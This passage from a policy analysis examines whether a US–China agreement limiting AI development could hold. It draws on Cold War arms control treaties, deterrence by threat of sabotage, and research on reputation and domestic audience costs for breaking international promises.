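Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 percent chance that the threat of sabotage would restrain the United States. The estimates are personal judgements, and the claims depend on each other. As Delaney notes, China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate. Doubt about the third claim therefore also weakens the second.

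A threat of attack may not be credible, first because an attack could escalate between nuclear powers. China might prefer to keep pace by copying American advances, and the United States might think China was bluffing. AI also has no obvious point at which an attack becomes justified. A country could expand its computing power a little at a time, so that no single increase seemed worth a war.

Delaney draws on Hendrycks and Khoja's reply to their critics to set out the counterarguments. One is that vague thresholds can still deter. No one knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, yet Russia is probably more careful than if it were sure of going unpunished. Another is that a country could begin with minor sabotage and increase it gradually, which would show where its limits lay and that it was serious, and give the two sides time to negotiate.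 A country worried enough to attack might also accept limits on its own AI in return, making it easier for the other to back down.

These replies answer the objection about thresholds better than the one about escalation. A campaign of sabotage can also increase in steps, but even the first step harms the other side and gives it a reason to retaliate. The threat of sabotage also works only while AI projects remain vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if better security ruled out covert sabotage, only the threat of open attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of this kind of deterrence might not want AI projects to have the highest level of security. But weaker security would also make theft easier and conflict with Mazarr's proposal to make each side's projects harder to destroy.

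Sabotage would not remove the need for verification either. Delaney thinks that without verification, each side would feel pressure to break out first. A threat of sabotage might still discourage an open bid for dominance, but sabotage is a poor response to a suspected breach. In the earlier example, a single alarm gave Washington 44 percent confidence that a breach had occurred. If it attacked at that level of confidence, it would more likely than not be attacking a country that had kept its word.

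## How US–Soviet arms treaties held without an enforcer

The United States and the Soviet Union suspected each other of cheating throughout the Cold War, yet they kept several nuclear arms treaties for years. Like an AI agreement between the United States and China, these treaties had no outside enforcer. A government that suspected a breach could complain, build more weapons or leave the treaty, usually after six months' notice. The treaties are therefore the best available test of whether repeated dealings, monitoring and the threat of retaliation can make two hostile powers keep an agreement, though the evidence is limited to a handful of treaties between one pair of rivals.

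### Silos that satellites could count

In Moscow in May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers, both silos on land and tubes in submarines, for five years. The United States could keep 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union 1,618. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site per side.

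Each side checked the other with photographic satellites. A silo took more than a year to build and could not be moved afterwards, so satellites would pass over it many times. Both agreements barred either side from interfering with the other's satellites or deliberately hiding forces from them. The threat of retaliation also discouraged interference, because a country that blinded its rival's satellites could expect to lose its own.

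A secret breach would have brought little advantage. A hundred extra silos would have given the Soviet Union about 6 percent more land-based launchers, while the United States had 41 missile submarines that no surprise attack could destroy all at once. The payoff from cheating (T) was therefore barely above the payoff from mutual restraint (C), and a breach could not end the repeated game. A nationwide missile defence was more worrying because it might have weakened retaliation, but it needed enormous radars that took years to build.

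The ABM Treaty also created the Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries discussed complaints in private. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance described several of these complaints in a 1978 report to the Senate.

| Problem | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In 1973 the United States saw new Soviet silos of an unusual design | Moscow said they were launch-control posts. American intelligence came to agree, and Washington closed the matter in 1977 |
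| A Soviet air-defence radar seemed to be tracking missiles in tests | The activity stopped soon after the United States complained |
| American shelters hid missile silos during building work | The United States cut the size of the shelters by almost half |
| In 1976 the Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old launchers | Moscow admitted the delay, finished the work within months and kept new missile submarines from sea trials until then |

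Vance had reason to present the commission favourably, because the administration was negotiating the next treaty. Still, the silo case shows that a long response window gives a country time to investigate a suspected violation. The United States spent about four years on what turned out to be a false alarm and lost nothing by waiting.

Both countries stayed close to the launcher limits, but the limits did not stop the arms race. The Interim Agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides fitted missiles with several warheads each. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s.

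### Keeping a treaty that never took effect

Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each side to 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, a limit that would later fall to 2,250. Within that total, no more than 1,320 could be missiles with multiple warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the Senate never held one.

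Both governments kept to most of SALT II's limits even though the treaty was never ratified. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. In 1985 he retired a missile submarine to make room for a new one under the limits. The Soviet Union also retired older submarines as it launched new ones, though it never made the required cut to 2,250 launchers and bombers and stayed near the 2,500 it had at signing.

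Washington had little to gain from an open arms race. Soviet factories were already producing large missiles that could carry more warheads than the treaty allowed, so Moscow could probably have expanded its arsenal faster. Each side could also watch most of what the other did, although the United States complained that Soviet engineers were encrypting missile-test data.

In May 1986, Reagan cited this encryption and a new Soviet missile as violations and said the limits would no longer bind the United States. That November, the US Air Force put its 131st bomber with cruise missiles into service, which took the total above the limit of 1,320. The Soviet government protested but said it would keep to the limits for the time being, whereas a strict tit-for-tat player would have answered with a breach of its own.

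The excess was a single bomber, and Reagan had also promised not to deploy more launchers than the Soviet Union, so the breach barely changed the military balance. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union since 1985, also wanted much deeper cuts. His patience was reasonable for a breach this small, but it is poor evidence of how a government would respond to a large one.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

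In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country and facing outwards, since a radar deep inside could help defend the whole territory. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia. Moscow said it was for tracking satellites, which the treaty permitted.

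The United States complained in the commission and then in public. In 1987 Gorbachev let three members of Congress visit the radar site, and the following month he stopped construction. In 1988 the United States said it would sign no new strategic arms treaty until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar. Gorbachev's government agreed to do so in September 1989, and in October Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

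The monitoring worked because it detected the radar before it was operational. The Soviet Union paid for an enormous building and never got any military use from it. Early detection also let Washington leave the existing treaty in place and use the next one as leverage. How much this pressure achieved is less clear, because the admission came from a new Soviet leader who wanted better relations for other reasons.

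Leaving the treaty might have been a serious mistake. A Soviet official's papers, which David Hoffman drew on in *The Dead Hand* (2009), suggest that planners chose the site largely to save money. A lawful alternative would have meant building on frozen ground in the far north. A violation meant to save money is weak evidence that a rival is preparing to break out of a treaty, but in a satellite photograph it looks the same as one that is part of such preparations.

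The ABM Treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

### Inspectors on the bases

Satellites are much worse at finding a missile on a truck than a fixed one. In December 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Many of these missiles were mobile and small enough to hide in a shed, so the treaty let inspectors visit bases at short notice and station themselves permanently outside one missile factory in each country. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, of which 1,846 were Soviet.

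The gain from secretly keeping a few of these missiles was small compared with the political damage if they were discovered. They could have hit European cities within minutes, but longer-range weapons could reach the same cities.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed in July 1991. Each side had more than 10,000 warheads, and the treaty limited each to 6,000, under its own counting rules, on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. Satellites cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, so inspectors checked a sample of missiles against the numbers each side had declared. The United States and Russia, which had taken over the Soviet role, both met the final limits in December 2001.

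The INF Treaty's inspections ended that year, as the treaty specified, but its ban continued. In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of developing and testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the Kremlin denied it and that the dispute contributed to the American withdrawal in 2019. Debris found in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had fired the missile there.

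The cheating began after the inspectors had left, but by then both countries also valued the ban less, because China, which had never signed the treaty, was building large numbers of the same kind of missile. The timing alone therefore doesn't show that the end of inspections caused the cheating.

### The germ weapons ban

The Soviet Union behaved differently under the Biological Weapons Convention, which it signed in April 1972, six weeks before SALT I. The convention banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. From about 1973, shortly before the ban took effect, the Soviet Union greatly expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made vaccines and other civilian products. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its weapons included anthrax, plague and smallpox.

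The convention did not provide for inspections. A state with a complaint could take it to the UN Security Council, where Moscow could veto an investigation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible. Solid evidence came only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

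Secrecy was worthwhile here because evidence of a breach was so ambiguous. A tank that grows anthrax looks much like one that grows bacteria for a vaccine, and satellite images show only the roof above it. Biological weapons also need no large stockpile in peacetime, since a small culture can grow into a large one within weeks. A missile force, by contrast, needs silos, test flights and special factories, each of which gives a rival another chance to detect it.

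In the α–β model, a 6 percent monthly chance of detection was enough to deter cheating when false alarms were rare. At that rate, a programme would have had about one chance in 30,000 of going undetected for 14 years, roughly the time from the convention's entry into force in 1975 to Pasechnik's defection. The real monthly chance of producing conclusive evidence must have been far lower.

The threat of retaliation was weak as well. Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, partly because his advisers saw little use for such weapons in a country with nuclear ones. If the United States had caught the Soviet Union cheating, it would have been very unlikely to rebuild a weapon it did not want. It could have responded in other ways, such as refusing trade or other treaties, but that would have required proof.

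Yet the Soviet Union also gained little from a weapon it never used, so temptation alone doesn't explain why it broke the treaty. Some Soviet officials believed that the United States had secretly continued its own programme. If they were sincere, the lack of inspections did harm both by hiding Soviet cheating from the Americans and by leaving Soviet leaders unable to check whether the United States had really stopped.

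### New START and the months after it

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed the last of these treaties, New START, in 2010. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not in use. The cap on unused launchers was meant to prevent a sudden expansion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the treaty allowed 18 short-notice inspections a year, gave every missile and bomber its own identifier, and required Russia to announce certain new missiles 48 hours before they left the factory.

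This monitoring broke down before the treaty ended. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. Russian officials said the country would stop sharing data but keep to the treaty's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control*. Washington called the suspension legally invalid and withheld some of its own information in return, a proportionate response that left both sides knowing less about each other.

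On 22 September 2025, Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia would then decide whether to continue what he called "voluntary, self-imposed restrictions", according to Gulf Today's *Putin offers Trump one year extension to nuclear weapons treaty* (2025). Trump at first called the offer a "good idea". Moscow still had no formal answer the day before the treaty expired, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026).

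That day, according to DW (2026), Trump called New START "badly negotiated" and "grossly violated" and asked for a new treaty. Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw then rejected the Russian offer outright. American officials objected that New START ignored Russia's many short-range nuclear weapons and left out China, whose arsenal is growing quickly. An arms agreement between two powers is less valuable to both when a third is free to build weapons, and an AI agreement could have the same problem.

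Russia stayed within the limits anyway. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told parliament on 11 February that Moscow would observe them as long as it saw Washington doing the same, according to Isachenkov (2026), in *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. This amounts to an unwritten self-enforcing arrangement, or at least Russia's half of one. The two sides reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding in Abu Dhabi, but a State Department official later denied knowing of one, according to Antiwar.com's *State Department Official* (2026).

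There is no public evidence that either country has since exceeded the old limits by a significant margin. Kristensen and colleagues judged in May 2026 that Russia's force still appeared to be below them. But they also estimated that Russian missiles carry about 1,596 warheads, 3 percent over the 1,550 limit, and estimates made without inspections are too rough to settle a difference of that size. The State Department had concluded that Russia may have slightly exceeded the limit during parts of 2024, though it was highly confident there was no large breach.

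The United States had about 1,370 warheads on its missiles in February 2026, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). It has many more in storage, and pressure to deploy them is growing. *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that Congress has funded reopening missile tubes on submarines and has ordered the Pentagon to plan for extra warheads on land-based missiles. The United States declared 800 launchers and bombers in 2023, exactly the limit, so reopened tubes would probably take it over unless it retired other launchers or bombers. At the end of October, Balzer was still urging the administration to load more warheads in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (2026), which suggests that it had not begun.

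Neither side has rushed to deploy more warheads, partly because doing so is slow. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could raise its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent. It could arm its bombers within days, but fully loading its submarines would take months and refitting its land-based missiles several years. The US Air Force says it is ready to add warheads if ordered, but it is unclear how long this would take, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. Neither side could gain much before the other noticed and followed. Some of the restraint may also be inertia, since both sides had planned their new forces around the treaty's limits.

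Diplomacy has not replaced the treaty. In August, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. On 19 November in Shenzhen, Trump, Putin and Xi announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The next day, Russian Deputy Foreign Minister Sergey Ryabkov saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin, Kommersant reported.

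### When rivals cooperate, and how much they give up

*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) examines how states misread each other and when rivals manage to cooperate. Much depends on the two sides' preferences. If each would rather race than accept equal limits (R > C), a situation called deadlock, reciprocity cannot produce cooperation until those preferences change. In a prisoner's dilemma, reciprocity can help, but only if each side can tell what the other has done. When the facts are unclear, negotiation has an advantage over signaling through actions alone, because negotiators can define a breach and agree on how to check for one.

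The treaties fit this account fairly well. SALT I came after the Soviet Union had caught up in missile numbers and satellites had made those numbers visible. The deep cuts came after Gorbachev had changed what the Soviet Union wanted. There are too few cases to tell which of these conditions mattered most, and one could easily tell a similar story about other outcomes.

States mostly keep their treaties, and *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that this may be because they promise so little. Other scholars had taken the high compliance as a sign that agreements need little enforcement. The paper measures the depth of an agreement by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements bring larger benefits, but they also make cheating more tempting, so they need stronger punishments.

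The repeated game shows how quickly this matters. In the next table, δ is 0.95 a month, and the payoffs are only illustrations.

| Agreement | T | C | R | Lowest δ^k that sustains restraint | Months of undetected cheating it can bear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1 | 1/6 | 34 |
| Deep | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5/7 | 6 |

The deep agreement is worth far more to both sides, but it breaks down unless they discover cheating within about six months. Decades of compliance with shallow agreements would be little evidence that the deep one could last.

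Their main opponents were Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that most violations come from vague texts or from governments that cannot carry out what they promised, so discussion and clarification do more good than punishment. The complaints Vance described seem to fit this account. But they arose under SALT I, which froze launcher numbers that neither side badly needed to raise and did not limit warheads. Downs and his co-authors would expect discussion and clarification to be enough for such an agreement.

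A better reply is that some treaties demanded more. The ABM Treaty stopped both countries from building nationwide defences, and the United States had planned a system with a dozen sites. The treaty may have demanded less than this suggests, because the Senate had let the first sites go ahead in 1969 only after a tied vote. The INF Treaty is the stronger example. It made both countries destroy modern missiles they had only recently deployed, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States. It also had by far the most intrusive inspections of its time, which supports the argument that more demanding promises need stronger enforcement.

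The record therefore shows that a deep agreement is possible, but it gives no reason to expect one to survive on the light monitoring that was enough for SALT. Warning lines and exchanges of testing methods between Washington and Beijing are shallower than any of these treaties, so even perfect compliance with them would be little evidence that a cap on frontier training would hold.

### Which of these conditions AI has

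An AI agreement could resemble a missile treaty or the germ weapons ban, depending on what it limited.

| Case | What AI shares with it | What is different for AI |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty | Giant data centres are visible from space. Better algorithms can make up for a cap on computing, as extra warheads made up for the cap on launchers | A building's exterior does not show what its chips are computing |
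| SALT II | Two governments could keep a cap that neither had ratified | A small excess in computing might matter more than one extra bomber |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Monitors might find a large banned facility before it is useful | A data centre can be useful within months, and ordinary ones look the same |
| INF and START | Inspectors could count chips and watch the few factories that make them | Most chips have civilian owners, and researchers remember their methods after a model is destroyed |
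| Biological Weapons Convention | Ordinary laboratories can do banned research, and its results are easy to copy | The largest experiments still need many chips, and a rival would want to answer in kind |
| New START after it expired | Each side could stay under a limit while it sees the other doing so | New software can spread across existing chips in days, while loading warheads takes months or years |

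A cap on very large training runs most resembles the missile treaties, because inspectors can start by counting objects. A ban on automated AI research is closer to the germ weapons ban, because both prohibit small experiments that can be done in buildings also used for permitted work. But the threat of retaliation is more believable for AI research, because either country would gladly resume it if it caught the other cheating, whereas the United States had no wish to match Soviet germ weapons.

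A more serious difference is that AI advances faster than Washington and Moscow resolved their disputes. They argued about the Krasnoyarsk radar for six years before the Soviet Union admitted the violation. At the rate METR measured in 2026, AI time horizons would double 20 times in six years. Even the few months Moscow took to deal with its late dismantling in 1976 would be long enough for a new generation of models to appear.

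The missile treaties also rested on each side's secure ability to retaliate, which no amount of ordinary cheating could take away. The United States and China have that ability today, and a breach of an AI agreement would leave their nuclear forces in place at first. Whether those forces would stay secure depends on how decisive a lead in AI could be, a point on which Mazarr disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues. If superintelligence could disable submarines and missiles, a single successful breach might remove the forces that made it safe to be patient.

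## Reputation and the domestic cost of breaking a promise

A country that breaks an agreement risks more than retaliation. The damage to its reputation may lead other governments to refuse new agreements with it or demand stricter terms. The leader responsible may also lose support at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. Either penalty could matter for AI, because it would apply even if the injured side could no longer catch up.

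### Reputation abroad

The legal scholar Andrew Guzman made reputation central to a theory of compliance in *How International Law Works* (2008). Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008) recounts his three reasons why states obey rules that nobody enforces: reciprocity, retaliation and reputation. Under the first two, the injured state stops complying or imposes some further punishment. Reputation depends on everyone who is watching, because a state that has kept its promises can ask for more in return for the next one if others expect it to deliver.

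Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, reply that a state has several reputations. Their example is the United States, which was behind on its United Nations dues while paying its NATO bills. Officials at each organisation planned around the US payment record with their own organisation and cared little whether the United States paid its debts in general.

A country loses less by breaking an agreement if it then loses only similar agreements, rather than all its others. Suppose breaking an agreement would gain a country 5 points, and it has ten other agreements worth 1 point each. If it would lose all ten, it would keep its word. If it would lose only the two most similar ones, it would come out 3 points ahead by cheating.

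Downs and Jones argue that when a state breaks one agreement, others will trust it less to keep a second only if the same kinds of pressure affect both agreements and the state values the second no more than the first. The first condition limits how far the reputational damage from breaking an AI agreement would spread. The main temptation to break one would be the prospect of a decisive advantage, which breaking a trade or climate agreement would not offer, so a breach would be weak evidence about how the country would behave in those fields. The second condition could extend the damage to lesser security agreements, since a government that broke one of the most valuable agreements it had ever signed might well break those too. But the United States and China have few such agreements with each other, and America's allies would hardly conclude from a breach against China that the United States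 would abandon them.

A good reputation can also mislead the other side. Downs and Jones describe a model by the economist Joel Sobel in which a player builds trust while the stakes are low and exploits it once they are high. Either government could faithfully use the new incident channel for years, giving up almost nothing, and then violate a cap on training when a breakthrough seemed close.

The political scientist Jonathan Mercer doubts that reputations form the way the theory requires. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), he argued that governments explain a rival's welcome behaviour by its circumstances and its unwelcome behaviour by its character. If China kept a compute cap, American officials might put this down to a shortage of chips, but if it broke the cap, they would call that typical. Rivals could then easily earn bad reputations with each other but rarely good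 ones. Mercer was studying reputations for resolve, the willingness to risk war, so his argument may not fully apply to keeping treaties. Downs and Jones agree with Mercer that a state has multiple, contradictory reputations, but they think governments have sound reasons for treating them separately.

### The American and Chinese records

The United States has left several major agreements this century, and the consequences varied. In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice that the country would leave the ABM Treaty. Russia still trusted the United States enough to sign a new treaty on nuclear warheads with Bush the following May, before the withdrawal took effect. In June, Russia reciprocated by abandoning START II, an earlier treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads.

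The Paris climate agreement is an even clearer example of how little a country can lose by leaving. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 without any penalty and left again in January 2026. But Paris lets each country set its own target, so the other members risked little by readmitting an unreliable country.

Leaving the Iran nuclear deal hurt the United States more. Trump pulled out in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year. When the Biden administration tried to restore the deal, Iranian negotiators wanted a guarantee that a later president would not leave again, which Biden could not give. The talks had other problems too, so the missing guarantee does not fully explain their failure. North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, still met Trump to discuss nuclear weapons a month after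 the American exit. This would make sense if breaking a promise to one country does little to a government's reputation with others, or if Kim did not plan to give up much.

In all three cases, a new president left the agreement, or announced the decision to leave, within a year and a half of taking office. A change of president would put the same pressure on an AI agreement, so Downs and Jones's first condition suggests that Beijing should worry even if Americans argue that such an agreement would be too important to treat like Paris. All three exits were open, so they are evidence that American commitments may be short-lived rather than that Washington would cheat in secret.

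China's record includes more disputes about what it promised. Standing beside President Obama in September 2015, Xi said that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. By 2018 American officials were reporting missiles there, which Beijing described as necessary defences. That same month in 2015, the two governments also agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking. Security companies saw Chinese intrusions fall, though the decline had begun before the agreement, and American officials later accused China of resuming them. In the trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy specified amounts of American exports. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought a little under 60 percent of what it had promised, but the pandemic disrupted trade almost as soon as the deal was signed.

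Each government therefore has reason to doubt the other, yet they have kept extending their trade truce. Bad reputations apparently do not stop them from making agreements, but may limit them to agreements like the truce, in which each side can quickly see a breach and respond to it.

### Audience costs at home

Fearon introduced the theory of audience costs in a 1994 article on international crises. In the model, two states dispute a prize, and neither knows how willing the other is to fight. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate. Backing down hurts a leader more as the crisis goes on, because the public has seen the leader make threats and then abandon them.

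Suppose war would do a leader 6 points of harm, and each week of public threats adds 1 point to the harm of backing down. After six weeks, backing down is as bad as war, and from then on the leader prefers to fight. If the public punishes backing down more harshly, so that each week adds 2 points, this takes three weeks. A rival who understands this should give way. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most, since voters can remove a leader. But war follows if both leaders reach the point where they prefer to fight before either learns how determined the other is.

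In the AI game, an audience cost reduces the payoff from breaching while the other side restrains, so signing the agreement would change the payoffs after all. With T = 4 and C = 3, a cost above 1 point for each leader turns the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. However, the public has to excuse a leader who races in response to the other side's breach. If American voters punished that as well, at a cost of 2 points, racing against a racing China would be worth −1 to the United States and restraining would be worth 0, so China could race without fear of retaliation.

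In a 2007 study, Michael Tomz tested whether people punish leaders for inconsistency. American respondents read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. The survey randomly varied the invader's type of government, motive and military strength, and whether its victory would hurt American interests. Some respondents read that the president had stayed out, while others read that the president had threatened to intervene, or had gone further, and then backed down. Compared with staying out, a verbal threat followed by inaction raised disapproval by 16 percentage points, and backing down after American soldiers had died raised it by 32 points. Respondents complained about inconsistency, lost credibility and incompetence.

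Tomz studied threats to act, but an AI agreement would be a promise not to act. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if the public values consistency, it should also punish a leader who promises not to do something and then does it. This is the closest case in the theory to a president who signs a cap on AI training and then breaks it.

Historical cases provide weaker evidence of audience costs than the experiments do. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of, and the public cared more about whether a policy was wise than whether it matched an earlier statement. In the Suez crisis of 1956, Britain and France gave Egypt a clear ultimatum, attacked, and withdrew within days. In a poll that September, 49 percent of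 British respondents had opposed such an ultimatum and 34 percent had favoured it. After the ceasefire, 53 percent approved of how Prime Minister Anthony Eden had handled the crisis. Eden soon resigned for health reasons, and the Conservatives won a larger majority in 1959.

One defence of the theory is that leaders avoid threats they might have to abandon, so the costs shape behaviour but rarely appear in the record. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes abandon threats, and that historians can see what happens next. They also suspect that surveys exaggerate the effect by drawing respondents' attention to the broken threat, which real news coverage may not do. They looked only at threats made during crises, so their study doesn't show whether the public would forgive a broken treaty as easily. A treaty has a text, which makes breaching it harder to explain away than backing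 down from a vague warning.

### Whether Chinese leaders face the same cost

Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that authoritarian leaders can face audience costs too, under three conditions. A domestic audience must be able to punish the leader, it must disapprove of backing down, and foreigners must be able to see both. Weeks found that other countries resisted threats from single-party states about as often as threats from democracies, which suggests they found the two equally credible.

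In *Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (2018), Li and Chen tested the second condition with 5,375 Chinese adults. They first repeated Tomz's experiment, then in a third survey replaced the threat with a promise to join a United Nations peacekeeping mission.

| What the government did | Rise in disapproval in China | Rise in Tomz's American survey |
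|---|---|---|
| Made a verbal threat, then did nothing | 12 points | 16 points |
| Used force without casualties, then withdrew | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and lost soldiers, then withdrew | 13 | 32 |
| Promised peacekeepers but sent none | 7.3 | not tested |
| Sent peacekeepers but withdrew them early | 10 | not tested |

Every row uses a government that stayed out as the comparison. The peacekeeping results matter most here because they concern a broken promise of cooperation. When Li and Chen asked people why they disapproved, 62 percent of those who gave a usable answer cited damage to China's international reputation. The reputational and domestic costs may therefore be linked, with citizens punishing a leader for making the country look unreliable abroad.

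The evidence for the first condition is weaker. When asked how they would express their disapproval, about half of the dissatisfied respondents said they would forward posts online, which falls far short of removing a leader, and roughly a quarter said they would do nothing. Weeks had expected insiders in the ruling party to hold leaders to account, but Li and Chen found a smaller effect among Communist Party members (6.3 points) than among other citizens (11 points). Their respondents came from an online panel and were younger, more urban and better educated than the population. The surveys also date from 2014 and 2015, when Xi had been in power for only a few years.

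Chinese leaders have ways to soften the public's reaction. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction after an explicit threat of force, but approved of vague threats that were not carried out. They also approved more of restraint when the government justified it by pointing to future success. Beijing could use that argument to defend a pause in AI development, or avoid audience costs by keeping its promises vague.

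*Can China Back Down?* (Quek and Johnston, 2018) used a hypothetical conflict with Japan to test how leaders could make concessions acceptable to the public. Accepting UN mediation, invoking China's peaceful identity and stressing the economic costs of war all seemed to help, while American military threats seemed to make the public more hostile. If the same is true of AI, a public American ultimatum over a suspected breach could make it harder for Beijing to admit the breach and return to compliance. A private query would carry less of this risk.

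Foreigners seem to take Chinese public opinion seriously when they can see it. In *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, a survey of experts from the Indo-Pacific, Britain and the United States, the American experts were the most confident that China would back down in a crisis kept out of public view. When the scenario included public opinion, they were among the most likely to raise their estimates of China's resolve. But the survey was about standing firm in a dispute, and American officials might find it much harder to believe that Chinese citizens would punish their government for secretly training a more powerful AI model.

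### Who would punish a broken AI agreement

No audience can punish a secret breach until someone exposes it. In the monthly game at δ = 0.95, keeping the agreement is worth 60 points. Cheating for *k* months and racing afterwards is worth 80 − 60δ^k. If exposure also brings an audience cost *a*, that cost arrives *k* months late and is worth aδ^k today. It deters cheating when:

a ≥ 20/δ^k − 60

If a breach would stay hidden for no more than 21 months, the threat of a permanent race is enough to deter it, and the audience cost *a* can be zero. If it would stay hidden for 24 months, *a* has to be at least 8.5 points. At 36 months, *a* has to be about 67 points, which is more than the whole agreement is worth. Audience costs might therefore make up for a slight delay in detection, but they are unlikely to make up for a long one. If the breach came to light only after a change of president,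 it would mostly embarrass the successor.

Chinese citizens might not learn of a breach by their government. Even if Washington published evidence of one, at the risk of exposing its source, Chinese censors could keep most of it from them. The participants in Li and Chen's experiments, by contrast, read that their government had broken its word.

Voters learn of an open breach at once, but the leader can blame the rival. Snyder and Borghard cite an experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz in which audience costs shrank dramatically when the president could point to new information. Reagan cited Soviet violations when he gave up the SALT II limits. A president who wanted to leave an AI agreement could claim that secret intelligence showed China cheating, and voters could not check the claim. Inspections with published findings would make a false accusation riskier for the leader,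 so they would strengthen domestic punishment as well as detection.

Another problem is that voters may not want restraint in the first place. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 adults in seven countries. Support for regulating AI was highest in China, Britain and the United States. Respondents also chose between pairs of hypothetical policies that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies made the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

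Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first. The preference was among the strongest in the United States. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the effect was weak enough that it could have been due to chance. They preferred national rules to international ones, while Americans had no clear preference. An American president who slowed AI down might therefore gain support for the policy itself, but would have less reason to expect extra credit for doing so through an agreement with Beijing. Chinese leaders could expect less support for slowing down and less credit for doing so through an agreement.

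The survey questions concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, and did not mention a race. Someone who wants safer AI at work might still punish a president who seemed to be letting China win. Opinion could also move quickly, since people who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly. A serious accident would probably make restraint more popular and a breach more politically damaging. But Lundgren and Tallberg found that respondents with high incomes, high education and professional jobs cared less about putting safety first, and leaders may hear more from people like them.

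No published experiment appears to have measured how people would judge a leader who broke an AI agreement. Tomz's design would be easy to adapt. Some respondents would read that the president had resumed large training runs after signing a cap with China, and others that the president had resumed them without having signed a cap. The difference in disapproval between the two groups would be the audience cost. If a third group read the first version with an added statement that the president had accused China of cheating first, researchers could measure how much of that cost the accusation removes.

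## Clear limits that both sides can recognise

Whether voters and foreign governments can recognise a breach depends partly on monitoring and partly on where an agreement draws the line. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained why some lines are easier to keep than others.

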